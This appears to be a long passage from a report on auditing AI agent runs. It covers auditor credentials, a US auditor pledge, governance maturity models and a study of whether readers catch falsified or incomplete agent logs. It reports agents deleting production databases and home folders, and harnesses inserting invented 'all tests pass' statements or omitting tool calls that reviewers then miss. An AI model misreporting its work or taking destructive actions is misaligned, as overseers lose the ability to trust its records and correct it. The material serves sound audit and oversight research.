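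A team can combine these skills, but not perfectly, because an auditor has to suspect that something is wrong with the code before thinking to ask the programmer about it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification bodies

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), which checks certifiers, reproduces the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form on which certification bodies show how they meet each clause.

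The standard separates generic from specific technical competence. The generic clause, 7.1.2, requires the certification body to write its own criteria. The body must define what knowledge and skills it needs, and at what depth, for each function, such as selecting a team, auditing, or reviewing the audit report. It must do the same for each technical area, which can be a field of AI such as language processing, an application such as fraud detection, or a combination of the two. Two certification bodies could therefore both comply and expect quite different depths of knowledge from their auditors.

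Clause 7.1.3 lists subjects that auditors must know, regardless of the criteria the body writes. Every auditor must meet some of the requirements, and the team can meet others together.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team together |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing in general | Can apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing principles | Technical aspects of the audited activity; tracing signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system |
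| Standards | ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification scheme | All the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Law | No separate requirement | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| AI concepts and methods | Terminology, the life cycle of an AI system, governance roles | Risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias |
| The client's sector | Its terminology, technologies, risks and practices | Codes of conduct on trustworthy AI; software development processes |
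| The client's products and organisation | No separate requirement | Algorithms, tools and methods, including machine learning; effects of structure and outsourcing |

According to a note to the generic clause, the standard relies on teams because certification draws on many kinds of competence that one person may not have.

The requirement to trace incidents comes closest to reviewing a run. If the email agent had sent a confidential file to a newspaper, the team would have to be able to connect that event with, for example, a missing approval procedure or an inadequate risk assessment, but would not need to reconstruct the agent's steps. The competence clauses cover the client's domain and the principles of auditing fairly well, but they do not mention reading logs or traces, or how agents misreport their own work.

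### How auditors demonstrate their competence

Clause 7.2.2 of the standard sets out how a certification body must show that its auditors are qualified. Each auditor needs education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems. They must have completed at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. They must also have completed at least ten audit days, or three full management system audits, in the past five years, supervised by a more experienced auditor.

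Those earlier audits don't have to concern AI. The clause accepts audits against ISO 9001, which covers quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Somebody could therefore meet the audit requirement by auditing how factories handle customer complaints, though they would still need the training and the year of work related to AI.

An audit team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Because the field is so new, the standard that sets this requirement, published in 2025, allows information security audits to substitute for AI audits for up to two years after its year of publication. A team leader appointed this month may therefore be leading an AI management system audit for the first time.

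The independence rules are strict. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, recommend specific solutions to them, or carry out their internal audits under any name. Under the general standard, people who have advised a client should normally stay off that client's audits for two years.

The standard also covers clients who withhold evidence. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether any relevant information, which could include source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show the team. If the body decides it cannot audit adequately without this information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. The auditor's judgement matters here too, because somebody has to recognise that the withheld material is necessary.

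### How a personal credential compares

ISO/IEC 42006 binds certification bodies, but individuals can also obtain credentials, such as the Lead Auditor certificate described in PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*. PECB issues the certificate under a separate international standard for certifying people, and intends it to show that the holder can audit an AI management system and lead an audit team.

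| Requirement | Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | PECB Lead Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Education | University level or equivalent | None listed |
| Work | Four years in information technology or data protection, including one related to AI systems | Five years, including two in AI management |
| Auditing | Ten audit days or three full audits, under supervision | 300 hours of audit activities |
| Examination | None of its own, but the auditor needs recognised qualifications | 80 multiple-choice questions in three hours, with a pass mark of 70% |
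| Evidence of skill | An evaluator watches the auditor conduct an audit | A CV and two references, besides the examination |
| Upkeep | Continuing training and audits, with monitoring by the certification body | 90 hours of relevant activity over three years |

At eight hours a day, 300 hours is about 37 days of auditing, nearly four times the ten-day minimum under ISO/IEC 42006. The activities that count include planning audits, reviewing documents, drafting reports and following up on nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement). Holders can also count private study and conferences towards the 90 hours they need to keep the certificate.

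The examination covers seven domains. The largest, with 19 questions, is on conducting an audit, and its syllabus includes interviewing, sampling, technical verification and corroborating evidence. A reviewer of runs would need several of these skills. For example, an auditor who understands corroboration has a reason to look for the gateway's log as well as the agent's.

Only 12 of the 80 questions cover the fundamentals of AI and AI management systems, including machine learning. A candidate needs 56 correct answers to pass, and the scheme mentions no minimum for each domain, so someone could apparently get all 12 wrong and still pass. None of the seven domains mentions AI system logs or traces.

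This is not necessarily a fault in the credential, since PECB tests whether people can audit a management system, and someone who does that well may rarely need to open the record of a particular run. But it would be a mistake to hire a certified Lead Auditor for the refund dispute and assume that the certificate covers the work.

### The White House commitment to hire outside auditors

Who counts as qualified has become a more pressing question in the United States, where the largest AI developers have promised to hire outside auditors within weeks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Desai reports that the accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the developers' internal controls work. It does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She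 thinks two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The reported wording sets no qualifications for the auditor and does not mention ISO/IEC 42006, a personal credential or experience with AI systems.

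Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of 6 December, the hiring deadline was still more than three weeks away.

An auditor who signs a contract in December may also have to accept the work before the company has settled its criteria, which the auditor would check first under ISAE 3000. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditor.

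Auditors themselves have asked for rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Like Desai's article, it was written by someone in the business, and qualification rules can exclude competent competitors as well as incompetent ones. But the worry about undercutting is reasonable, because a buyer who can't tell a careful review from a superficial one has little reason to pay more for the careful one.

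European officials have gone further towards defining who is qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop with specialists from 19 organisations, where the Commission's AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The scores would apply to evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Evaluators should have relevant domain expertise and evaluation skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

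The participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and the AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change. The proposal also concerns people who evaluate models, whose experience should help them recognise how a model fails. They would still need to know how to judge whether the record of a particular run is complete.

### What the credentials do not measure

These requirements mostly cover what an auditor has studied and where and how long they have worked, and they do not measure how often the auditor finds a fault when there is one. Neither the competence clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 nor the PECB scheme includes a test in which candidates examine finished runs with known faults, although researchers have measured how accurately people read agent traces.

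The general standard comes closer to such a test than the years and hours suggest. A competent evaluator must watch a new auditor conduct an audit before a certification body authorises them, and the body must show that its methods for evaluating competence are effective. An observer can see whether the auditor chooses a sensible sample, asks for corroboration and records the answers properly, but will notice a missed fault only if they have found it themselves. Later monitoring draws on audit reports and on feedback from clients and the market. It has the same weakness, because a client whose auditor missed something either doesn't know about it or has little reason to complain.

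A direct test would need to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every run would catch every fault. Suppose a candidate examines 100 finished runs, of which 20 contain a known fault. She flags 16 of the faulty runs and 4 of the sound ones, so her detection rate is 16/20, or 80%, and her false alarm rate is 4/80, or 5%.

How far anyone should trust her findings also depends on which runs she reviews. If she checks 1,000 ordinary runs and 10 are faulty, she will on average flag 8 of those and about 50 sound ones, so only about one in seven of her flags will be correct. If she checks 1,000 disputed runs with the same skill and half are faulty, she will flag 400 faulty runs and 25 sound ones, so about 94% of her flags will be correct. A client cannot infer either rate from her five years of work and 300 hours of auditing.

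Experience probably helps auditors, but it may be a less reliable sign of ability here than in many other professions. People learn from experience mainly when they find out that they were wrong, and an auditor who overlooks a hard-coded refund may never hear about it. Experience with management systems might also carry over poorly to agent traces, since an auditor can spend years checking whether procedures exist without ever having to work out what a changed line of code does.

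The gap is wider when the reviewer is a model, because a model has no degree, employment history or supervised audit days. The only comparable evidence of its competence is its performance on runs where the answer is already known. There is no obvious reason to require less evidence from human reviewers.

This objection weakens the case for relying on credentials, but not the argument about competence. The non-programmer in the refund example still reaches the wrong finding from a perfect record, whatever certificates they hold. Credentials cannot show how common such errors are among the people who review runs, and without that figure nobody can say whether poor reading undermines more findings than missing records do.

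A firm that needs someone to review its coding agent could learn a lot about candidates by giving each one twenty old records to review, some with faults that its engineers have planted. But the engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so a candidate who finds every hard-coded answer might still miss a method of cheating that nobody at the firm has seen.

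## The view that depth of implementation is the main limit

In Zhao's email example, the firm lost an hour of server log, apparently because it had no routine for protecting the log while it moved its storage. A better log format or a better auditor would not have prevented the loss.

Depth of implementation is how far a required control operates in actual runs rather than only on paper. People who consider it the main limit argue that good records and capable reviewers appear only where an organisation has built them into its daily work. A developer might design an excellent log format in a week, but the log will help a reviewer months later only if somebody preserves its fields each time the harness changes and notices when entries stop arriving. The reviewer also needs access to the gateway's log, enough time to read it, and the authority to report an unwelcome finding, none of which a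 logging standard or a personal certificate can supply.

Published standards leave much of this work to the firm. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), they clarify what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where it should check an approval threshold or what evidence it must capture to replay a disputed action. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for governing AI in companies, describes a customer-support agent that might use an outdated policy, call a tool with broader permissions than the user has, or skip an approval. The model may have done exactly what it was told, but the failure is that the checks around it were missing, and the logs may have too little detail to reconstruct what happened.

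One weakness of this argument is that a firm with hardly any controls can still leave good evidence. If its mail provider logs every delivery, for example, a reviewer could establish that the agent emailed a newspaper. Depth matters more when the firm wants to show that a run complied, because it cannot produce a record of an approval that never happened. Where shallow implementation does harm only by producing poor records and unprepared reviewers, it is more a cause of the other two limits than a separate limit. Someone deciding what to fix may still want to start with implementation.

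### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish between how well a control is designed and whether it operated. *PCAOB 5*, a chapter in a Wiley guide for practitioners, defines a design deficiency as a necessary control that is missing, or one that would not meet its objective even if it worked as designed. If a firm wants to protect confidential information, a rule that requires approval only for emails with attachments has a design deficiency, because the agent can type the information into the message. A better rule can still fail in operation if an administrator switches off the approval step during a busy week.

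SOC 2 reports show customers this distinction. Accountants issue them on companies that provide services to others, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, publishes the guide for these examinations. The reports cover controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, commonly 12 months but sometimes as short as six or as long as 18.

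For a Type 2 report, auditors test a sample of days across the period, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. Such testing gives much better evidence than a policy document, but it can miss a short failure. Suppose the approval step was off for 5 of the year's 250 working days, and the auditor picks 25 days at random. The chance that the sample includes none of those 5 days is (225/250) × (224/249) × (223/248) × (222/247) × (221/246), or about 59%. The auditor could do the work properly and find no failure, even though a customer's file went out without approval on one of those days.

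It is also a mistake to conclude from a broken control that a run went wrong. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, a company can have a material weakness in its controls even when its accounts contain no material misstatement. Similarly, an email approval step can be broken for a month in which the agent sends nothing it shouldn't. A report on a control therefore helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still needs evidence from the run itself.

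### One control in three forms

The rule "a person approves every external email" can exist at three depths, and each leaves a reviewer with different evidence.

| Form of the control | What a reviewer can establish about one email | How the control can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The firm required approval when the agent sent the email | No software stops an unapproved email |
| Configured setting | The approval step was on at that time, if the firm kept a history of its settings | The agent reaches the mail server through another tool |
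| Shown in each run | A named person approved this recipient and this attachment before delivery | The person approves without reading |

Sure makes a similar distinction in a set of questions for assessing a company. Policies that exist as documents and training material are a weak sign, while policies that produce decisions as the agent runs, such as allowing an action, refusing it or sending it to a person, are a strong one. Each decision should leave a record of at least the policy's identifier and version, the attributes the software evaluated, the result, the time, and any approval or exception. For the email rule, the attributes would have to include the recipient and the attachment's hash.

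The configured setting is the form most likely to mislead a reviewer, because a screenshot of an approval step turned on looks like evidence of what happened in a run. The screenshot shows only how one route was configured when it was taken. To rely on it as evidence about an email sent in March, the reviewer would also need the history of the setting and some reason to believe that the agent had no other way to send it.

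Sure also suggests scoring each control from 0 to 3: not visible (0), documented but manual (1), implemented in selected systems (2), and implemented as a reusable control across the company (3). The scale measures how widely a company has implemented a control, so a company could score 3 for its approval step even if that step was switched off on the day of the run under review.

### Where maturity models come from

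Sure's scale is a simple maturity model, which places an organisation or product on a level according to the practices it has in place. The best-known predecessor of such models is the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed with funding from the US Department of Defense. The department needed to judge contractors before they had written the software, and it could do this by examining how they worked.

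The Capability Maturity Model has five levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. At the initial level, success depends largely on individual effort. At the repeatable level, an organisation can carry out a similar project again, and at the defined level, its projects share a common process. It measures that process at the managed level and uses the measurements to improve it at the optimizing level. Measurement comes after a common process because the measurements mean little if every team works differently. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) later combined several models of this kind.

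Maturity models can be staged or continuous. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) explains that each level of a staged model has a fixed set of required practices. A continuous model gives each area its own level. Suppose a firm reaches level 4 in logging, access control and incident response but only level 1 in approvals. If level 2 of a staged model requires working approvals, the whole firm is at level 1. Under a continuous model, the firm would have separate levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1. Averaging them to 3.25 would hide the weakness that matters most to someone reviewing an unapproved email.

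Who assigns the level also matters. In a CMMI appraisal, an assessment team collects evidence, whereas the maintainers of open-source projects certify themselves for the OpenSSF Best Practices badge. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) offers a six-level scale for companies to rate themselves on how they govern decision-making authority, and presents it as a planning tool that has not been empirically validated. Self-assessment is quick, and a firm that only wants to plan its next investment has little reason to overstate its level, but it has a reason to do so once customers choose suppliers by level.

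Naik and colleagues also record the strength of the evidence separately from the rating, so a capability a developer describes does not count the same as one an agent demonstrates in runs. Their own model for agents has levels from 0 to 7 stripes. They rated 30 public releases from code and documents alone, and none of these could get more than two stripes.

### The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model

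Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, applies the idea to companies that run many agents. He wants to solve agent sprawl, the uncontrolled spread of redundant, ungoverned or conflicting agents across a business. His Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels and covers 12 governance domains. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

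He divides sprawl into five patterns and links each to a model of its cost. Arslan (2026), in *AI Agent Sprawl Signs & Checklist to Manage Sprawl*, gives short definitions, and each pattern would also cause trouble for someone reviewing a run:

- Functional duplication means that several agents do the same task for different teams. The reviewer may have to work out which of them acted.
- Shadow agents operate outside IT governance and appear in no register, so the reviewer may not know that there is a log to request.
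- Orphaned agents keep running after their purpose has expired. There may be nobody left who can explain what the agent was supposed to do.
- Permission creep means that an agent accumulates permissions beyond its original scope. The log can show a valid permission that nobody would have granted for the current task.
- Unmonitored delegation occurs when agents pass work along a chain without anyone tracking authorisation, which makes it hard to find the person who started the task.

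Acharya tested the model in 750 simulation runs across five business scenarios and the five levels, or 30 per combination if he divided them evenly. Compared with level 1, organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 94.3% lower sprawl scores, 96.4% fewer risk incidents and a 32.6% higher effective rate of task completion. All differences between levels were statistically significant, with effect sizes above 2, meaning the averages were more than two standard deviations apart.

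These figures come from a simulation, so the effect of better governance follows from the assumptions the researcher built in, and enough repetitions can make almost any built-in difference statistically significant. A real company that moved from level 1 to level 4 might see much smaller benefits than the simulation produced. The simulation measured cost, incidents, efficiency and decision quality, but Acharya did not test whether a reviewer could reconstruct what an agent had done in one run.

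### The Decision Evidence Maturity Model

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, makes that the central question. He criticises what he calls the container fallacy, the assumption that an organisation has enough evidence because it has a container for evidence, such as an audit log or a signed permission. A firewall log might show that a tool call was allowed but not what the call then did to the database.

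He treats sufficiency as a relation, S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E, between a question Q, a property of the decision P, and the set of evidence that survived from the available sources E. A tool log can be enough to establish which command an agent ran but useless for establishing who authorised it. The model has eight such properties: who acted, on whose authority, within what limits, under which policy, on what basis, with which data and resources, at what stage of the system's life, and with what strength of verification.

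The five levels describe how well an organisation can answer a specific question about a specific decision. The last column below applies them to the question "Who approved this email to a press address?"

| Level | What the organisation can do | Time to answer | For the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | People gather evidence by hand after a challenge | Days to weeks | Staff search inboxes and chat messages |
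| 2. Process-attested | Committees and control documents exist, but people still reconstruct decisions by hand | Hours to days | Staff produce the approval policy, then search for the approval |
| 3. Property-instrumented | The system captures named properties as it runs, and software assembles them | Minutes to hours | A query returns the approver, the grant and the policy version |
| 4. Sufficiency-tested | Someone has tried a set of questions on the records and marked each as pass or fail | Not specified | The firm already knows whether it can answer |
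| 5. Continuously attested | Monitoring triggers an alarm if the evidence deteriorates, including after retraining or a migration | Not specified | An alarm sounds when a storage move interrupts the grant log |

The change of question is clearest at level 2. A firm could have a governance committee, a complete set of policies and a high rating on an organisation-wide model, and still need two days to find out who approved one email. Solozobov notes that an organisation can rate highly yet fail on a specific audit question. Assessors who ask whether the process exists would answer yes in both cases.

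Each property gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest among the properties the questions test. If a question depends on both who acted and the basis of the decision, a system at level 4 for who acted and level 2 for the basis is at level 2 overall.

Solozobov applied his method to public accounts of three incidents. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. A month later, an anonymous user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its agent had run a command to delete their home folder. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code wiped the infrastructure of a course platform, DataTalks.Club, along with two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator restored from backups. In each case the accounts established who acted and what the action was, but not which policy or permissions had authorised it.

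All three scored 57.1% for completeness. Solozobov's software merges two of the eight properties, leaving seven. Two were fully recoverable and counted 1 each, two were partly recoverable and counted 0.5 each, and two were missing and counted 0. The seventh, the agent's reasoning, counted 1, so the score was 4/7. Solozobov gives reasoning full credit because a reviewer can instead examine the limits within which the agent acted. That is hard to justify here, because the public accounts omit those limits. Without that credit, the score would be 3/7, or about 43%. The companies may hold better records than they published.

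He also ran the method on 140 invented scenarios but warns that the design was self-fulfilling, since he wrote both the scenarios and the rules that scored them. He proposes thresholds between levels but leaves their calibration to a separate benchmark.

### Assurance levels for audits of frontier developers

A level on a maturity scale is only as trustworthy as the check used to verify it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for the check itself, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. Naik and colleagues point to an older scheme that also grades the check separately, the Common Criteria for security products, in which evaluators can examine the same security functions at any of seven degrees of rigour.

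At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor can mainly report on the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

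The access they mean includes model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. For the email rule, an auditor with little access might have to accept the firm's statement that the approval step is always on. An auditor with more access could read the setting's history and ask the people who approve emails how they do it.

Even a deep audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold. A reviewer examining a run from June could then see whether an audit from March still applied to the system that produced the run.

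### The case for checklists and levels

Levels are popular partly because they are quick to assess. Someone can check in a few minutes whether a firm has an approval step, while reading a run of several thousand steps could take days. A firm can also find out that it lacks the basics without a long investigation. Arslan cites an IBM figure that only 18% of organisations keep a complete, up-to-date list of the agents they run. Organisations without such a list may struggle to find the right record, let alone judge its quality.

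A common scale also lets outsiders compare firms and ask better questions. Wolf & Company advises readers who receive a Type 1 SOC report to ask why the firm chose that type and whether it plans to obtain a Type 2, which a customer can ask without knowing anything about internal controls.

For the firm itself, the main benefit may be a sensible order of work. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) defends maturity models as a way to measure progress, identify gaps and plan improvements. In its own model, shared access controls and logging come at level 2, and a central system that coordinates agents across workflows comes at level 4. A hospital that wanted to start with the central system would see that it should first be able to tell which agent did what.

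### Activity and effect

The main criticism is that most of these scales record what an organisation does about governance, not whether that governance works. An organisation can hold every scheduled committee meeting without making its runs any easier to review. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes this objection to Acharya's model and to similar ones from vendors and consultants, arguing that they measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them.

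They also object to plain averages. They score four layers from 0 to 1: control of the individual agent, interaction between agents, human supervision, and operation of the whole fleet. The overall score is 0.6 times the lowest layer plus 0.4 times the average. A company that scores 1 on three layers and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75 but gets an overall score of 0.30. When they scored 35 deployments from public documents, all fell in the lowest band because none showed any monitoring of how agents interact. They counted anything undisclosed as absent, so some of those companies may have controls they never disclosed.

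In Solozobov's model, a firm's overall level is its lowest score, which depends on which properties the questions test. A firm that chooses its own questions can therefore leave out "on whose authority?" and raise its level without changing its system. Solozobov lists this as a way to game the ratings, along with quoting the most lenient threshold and installing extra logs for show. The safeguard is to have someone outside the firm choose the questions, preferably after the runs have finished.

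A control can also operate every time and achieve nothing. Suppose one employee approves 1,200 external emails in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. Every email has a logged grant that names the recipient and the attachment, the gateway's log matches, and an alarm would sound if either log stopped. The firm could reach level 5 in Solozobov's model for the question of who approved an email, and an auditor could correctly find that a person had approved them all. None of that evidence would show whether she had stopped reading the emails months ago.

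## Can a careful reader detect a false or incomplete record?

The employee who approved an email every 24 seconds had probably stopped reading, but even a reviewer who reads every line can reach a wrong finding if the record includes something that never happened or omits something that did. People who want to improve reviewers expect a careful one to notice, because a false entry should conflict with another entry and a missing one should leave a gap. Those who want to improve the record are less hopeful, because the same harness wrote every entry and a false account may therefore be as consistent as a true one.

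The most direct test so far is *Hearsay*, which Jiahong Dai and colleagues released in September 2026 and extended with new runs in November. They call a record hearsay if only its writer vouches for it, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

### How the study worked

Dai and colleagues gave coding agents fourteen tasks, each with a fault to repair and a failing test. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software faults. The agents ran in five harnesses: three finished products (aider, cline and opencode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes.

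| Set of runs | Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 |
| Second-driver | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 |
| Third-vendor | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then reviewed the runs one at a time. For each run, each model received the harness's record and two files from outside the harness (the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end). It had to identify the agent's steps and the fault, and determine whether the agent fixed the fault and whether anyone had altered the record. Gemini reviewed only the primary runs. Thirty-three human volunteers repeated parts of this work on samples.

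The readers also had to quote the passages they relied on, and a fixed rule labelled each passage according to who wrote it. In one record, a tool message reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". Under the rule, the first passage counted as corroborated and the second as the agent's own words. Counting tool output as corroborated is lenient, because the harness enters that output in the record and could have changed it.

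The researchers registered their procedures and predictions in advance. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the researchers list the ones that did not.

### What a harness's own record guarantees

Before testing any readers, Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, and one of these adds a checksum that it calculates itself. The other thirteen have neither. An earlier survey by Nian and colleagues similarly found only two approaches that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

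A model scored the sixteen frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen and gave partial credit on the other. Two people rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one, so the result depends on the models' reading of the code. The audit also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

A developer might respond by adding a hash chain. The researchers added one to aider and then modified the harness so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records.

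The chain showed only that nobody had changed an entry after the harness wrote it. It could not expose the invented statement, which nobody had changed, or the missing reply, which had never been an entry. Some designers of such systems acknowledge these limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal of its tamper-evident recorder, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns that a valid signature does not show that every recorded event is true.

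Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, or adds an argument that SWE-agent does not recognise, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, without saving the reply or the rejection. In the third-vendor runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls are missing from the record, across 19 of 28 runs. If one of them had been an attempt to edit the test file, a reviewer would see no sign of it in the record.

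Of 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most of the harnesses therefore kept fairly faithful records in these tests, but a reviewer could not have told from a record alone whether it was misleading.

### What readers got right and what they overrated

The readers were quite good at naming the fault. The table gives their results on the primary runs.

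| Reader | Named the fault from the final code alone | Named the fault with the record | Citations corroborated, by the rule | Citations corroborated, by the reader's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 74% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 81% | 48% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had also driven these runs, which could have helped it, but it still named the fault in 83% of the second-driver runs and 88% of the third-vendor ones. The level depends more on who does the grading. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three grading models accepted it, and the strictest model alone would have given 72%, 49% and 59%. Five volunteers also each read one record per task, and a majority named the fault in 11 of the 14.

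Claude named the fault in 91% of runs with the harness's record and in 64% with just the two outside files. When the researchers replaced the harness's record with their own capture of the processes, file changes and terminal output, Claude named the fault in 86% of runs. A reviewer who only wants to know what the fault was may therefore lose little by using such a capture instead of the harness's record.

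All three models overrated their evidence, by 18, 55 and 46 points. Someone who relies on such a review may be told that test output confirmed the repair when the only source is the agent's statement that the tests passed. Before the third-vendor runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points in those runs, and it did so by 30. Some citations also quote passages that appear nowhere in the material (4%, 7% and 15% for the three models).

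The labelling rule seems reasonable, since five volunteers agreed with its labels on 82 of 100 citations. In 10 of the other 18 cases, they could not find a passage that had been found using the rule. In 7, they thought the label was too generous, which would mean that readers overrated the citations slightly more than measured.

### How often readers noticed an alteration

To test whether readers could detect altered records, Dai and colleagues took 115 records from the primary runs and changed a copy of each in one place. They removed an entry in 46 copies, added an invented entry in 41, and rewrote an entry in 28, for example by turning a failing test into a passing one. Model readers saw the original and the altered copy in separate sessions. Twenty of the volunteers judged the copies, three to each copy, and nobody saw both versions of a record.

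| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Removed entries noticed | Rewritten entries noticed | Invented entries noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini's large lead in detection has to be read alongside its false alarms in the second column. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading a detection rate can be without them. He planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk and showed a model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of cases. But it had received exactly the same text as for the sound runs, so those figures were only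 the rates at which it flagged sound runs.

He therefore subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Doing the same here gives 43.5 points for both Gemini and Claude, 29 for DeepSeek and 27 for the human panel. Gemini was no better than Claude at telling the copies apart, but it flagged more records as altered. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five of Gemini's. The researchers had replaced repeated passages with placeholders, which seems to have raised Gemini's false alarm rate by about ten points.

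The alterations were also unusually hard to spot. The researchers showed a Claude model each original side by side with its altered copy, and at first it picked the altered one 84% of the time. They then repaired their script over five rounds, for instance by correcting token counts that no longer matched, until the model was right only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than chance. These rates therefore measure how well readers detect careful changes, and a clumsy edit would probably be easier to notice.

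The readers detected one kind of falsehood, an invented test report, more often when the researchers asked directly whether the record was a faithful account of the run. Of the 28 false aider records, 14 contained such a report. Claude flagged all 14 and DeepSeek flagged 11. The report mentioned a test run that had left no output in the record, which a suspicious reader could notice. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented report as the agent's own words in all 14 cases.

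Suspicion did not help the models detect missing replies. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with missing replies as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could tell a record with a missing reply from a complete one, as expected from Zhao's proof that a log written only by the audited party cannot support a claim of compliance.

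### Comparing two records of the same run

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its own record. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities independently, using processes outside the harness's control. One part of their record logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs the processes that start and the files that change.

Software then compares the independent record with the harness's own in both directions:

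- It looks up each item from the independent record in the harness's record. If an item is missing there, the harness omitted it.
- It looks up each item from the harness's record in the independent record. If there is no match, somebody invented or rewrote the item.

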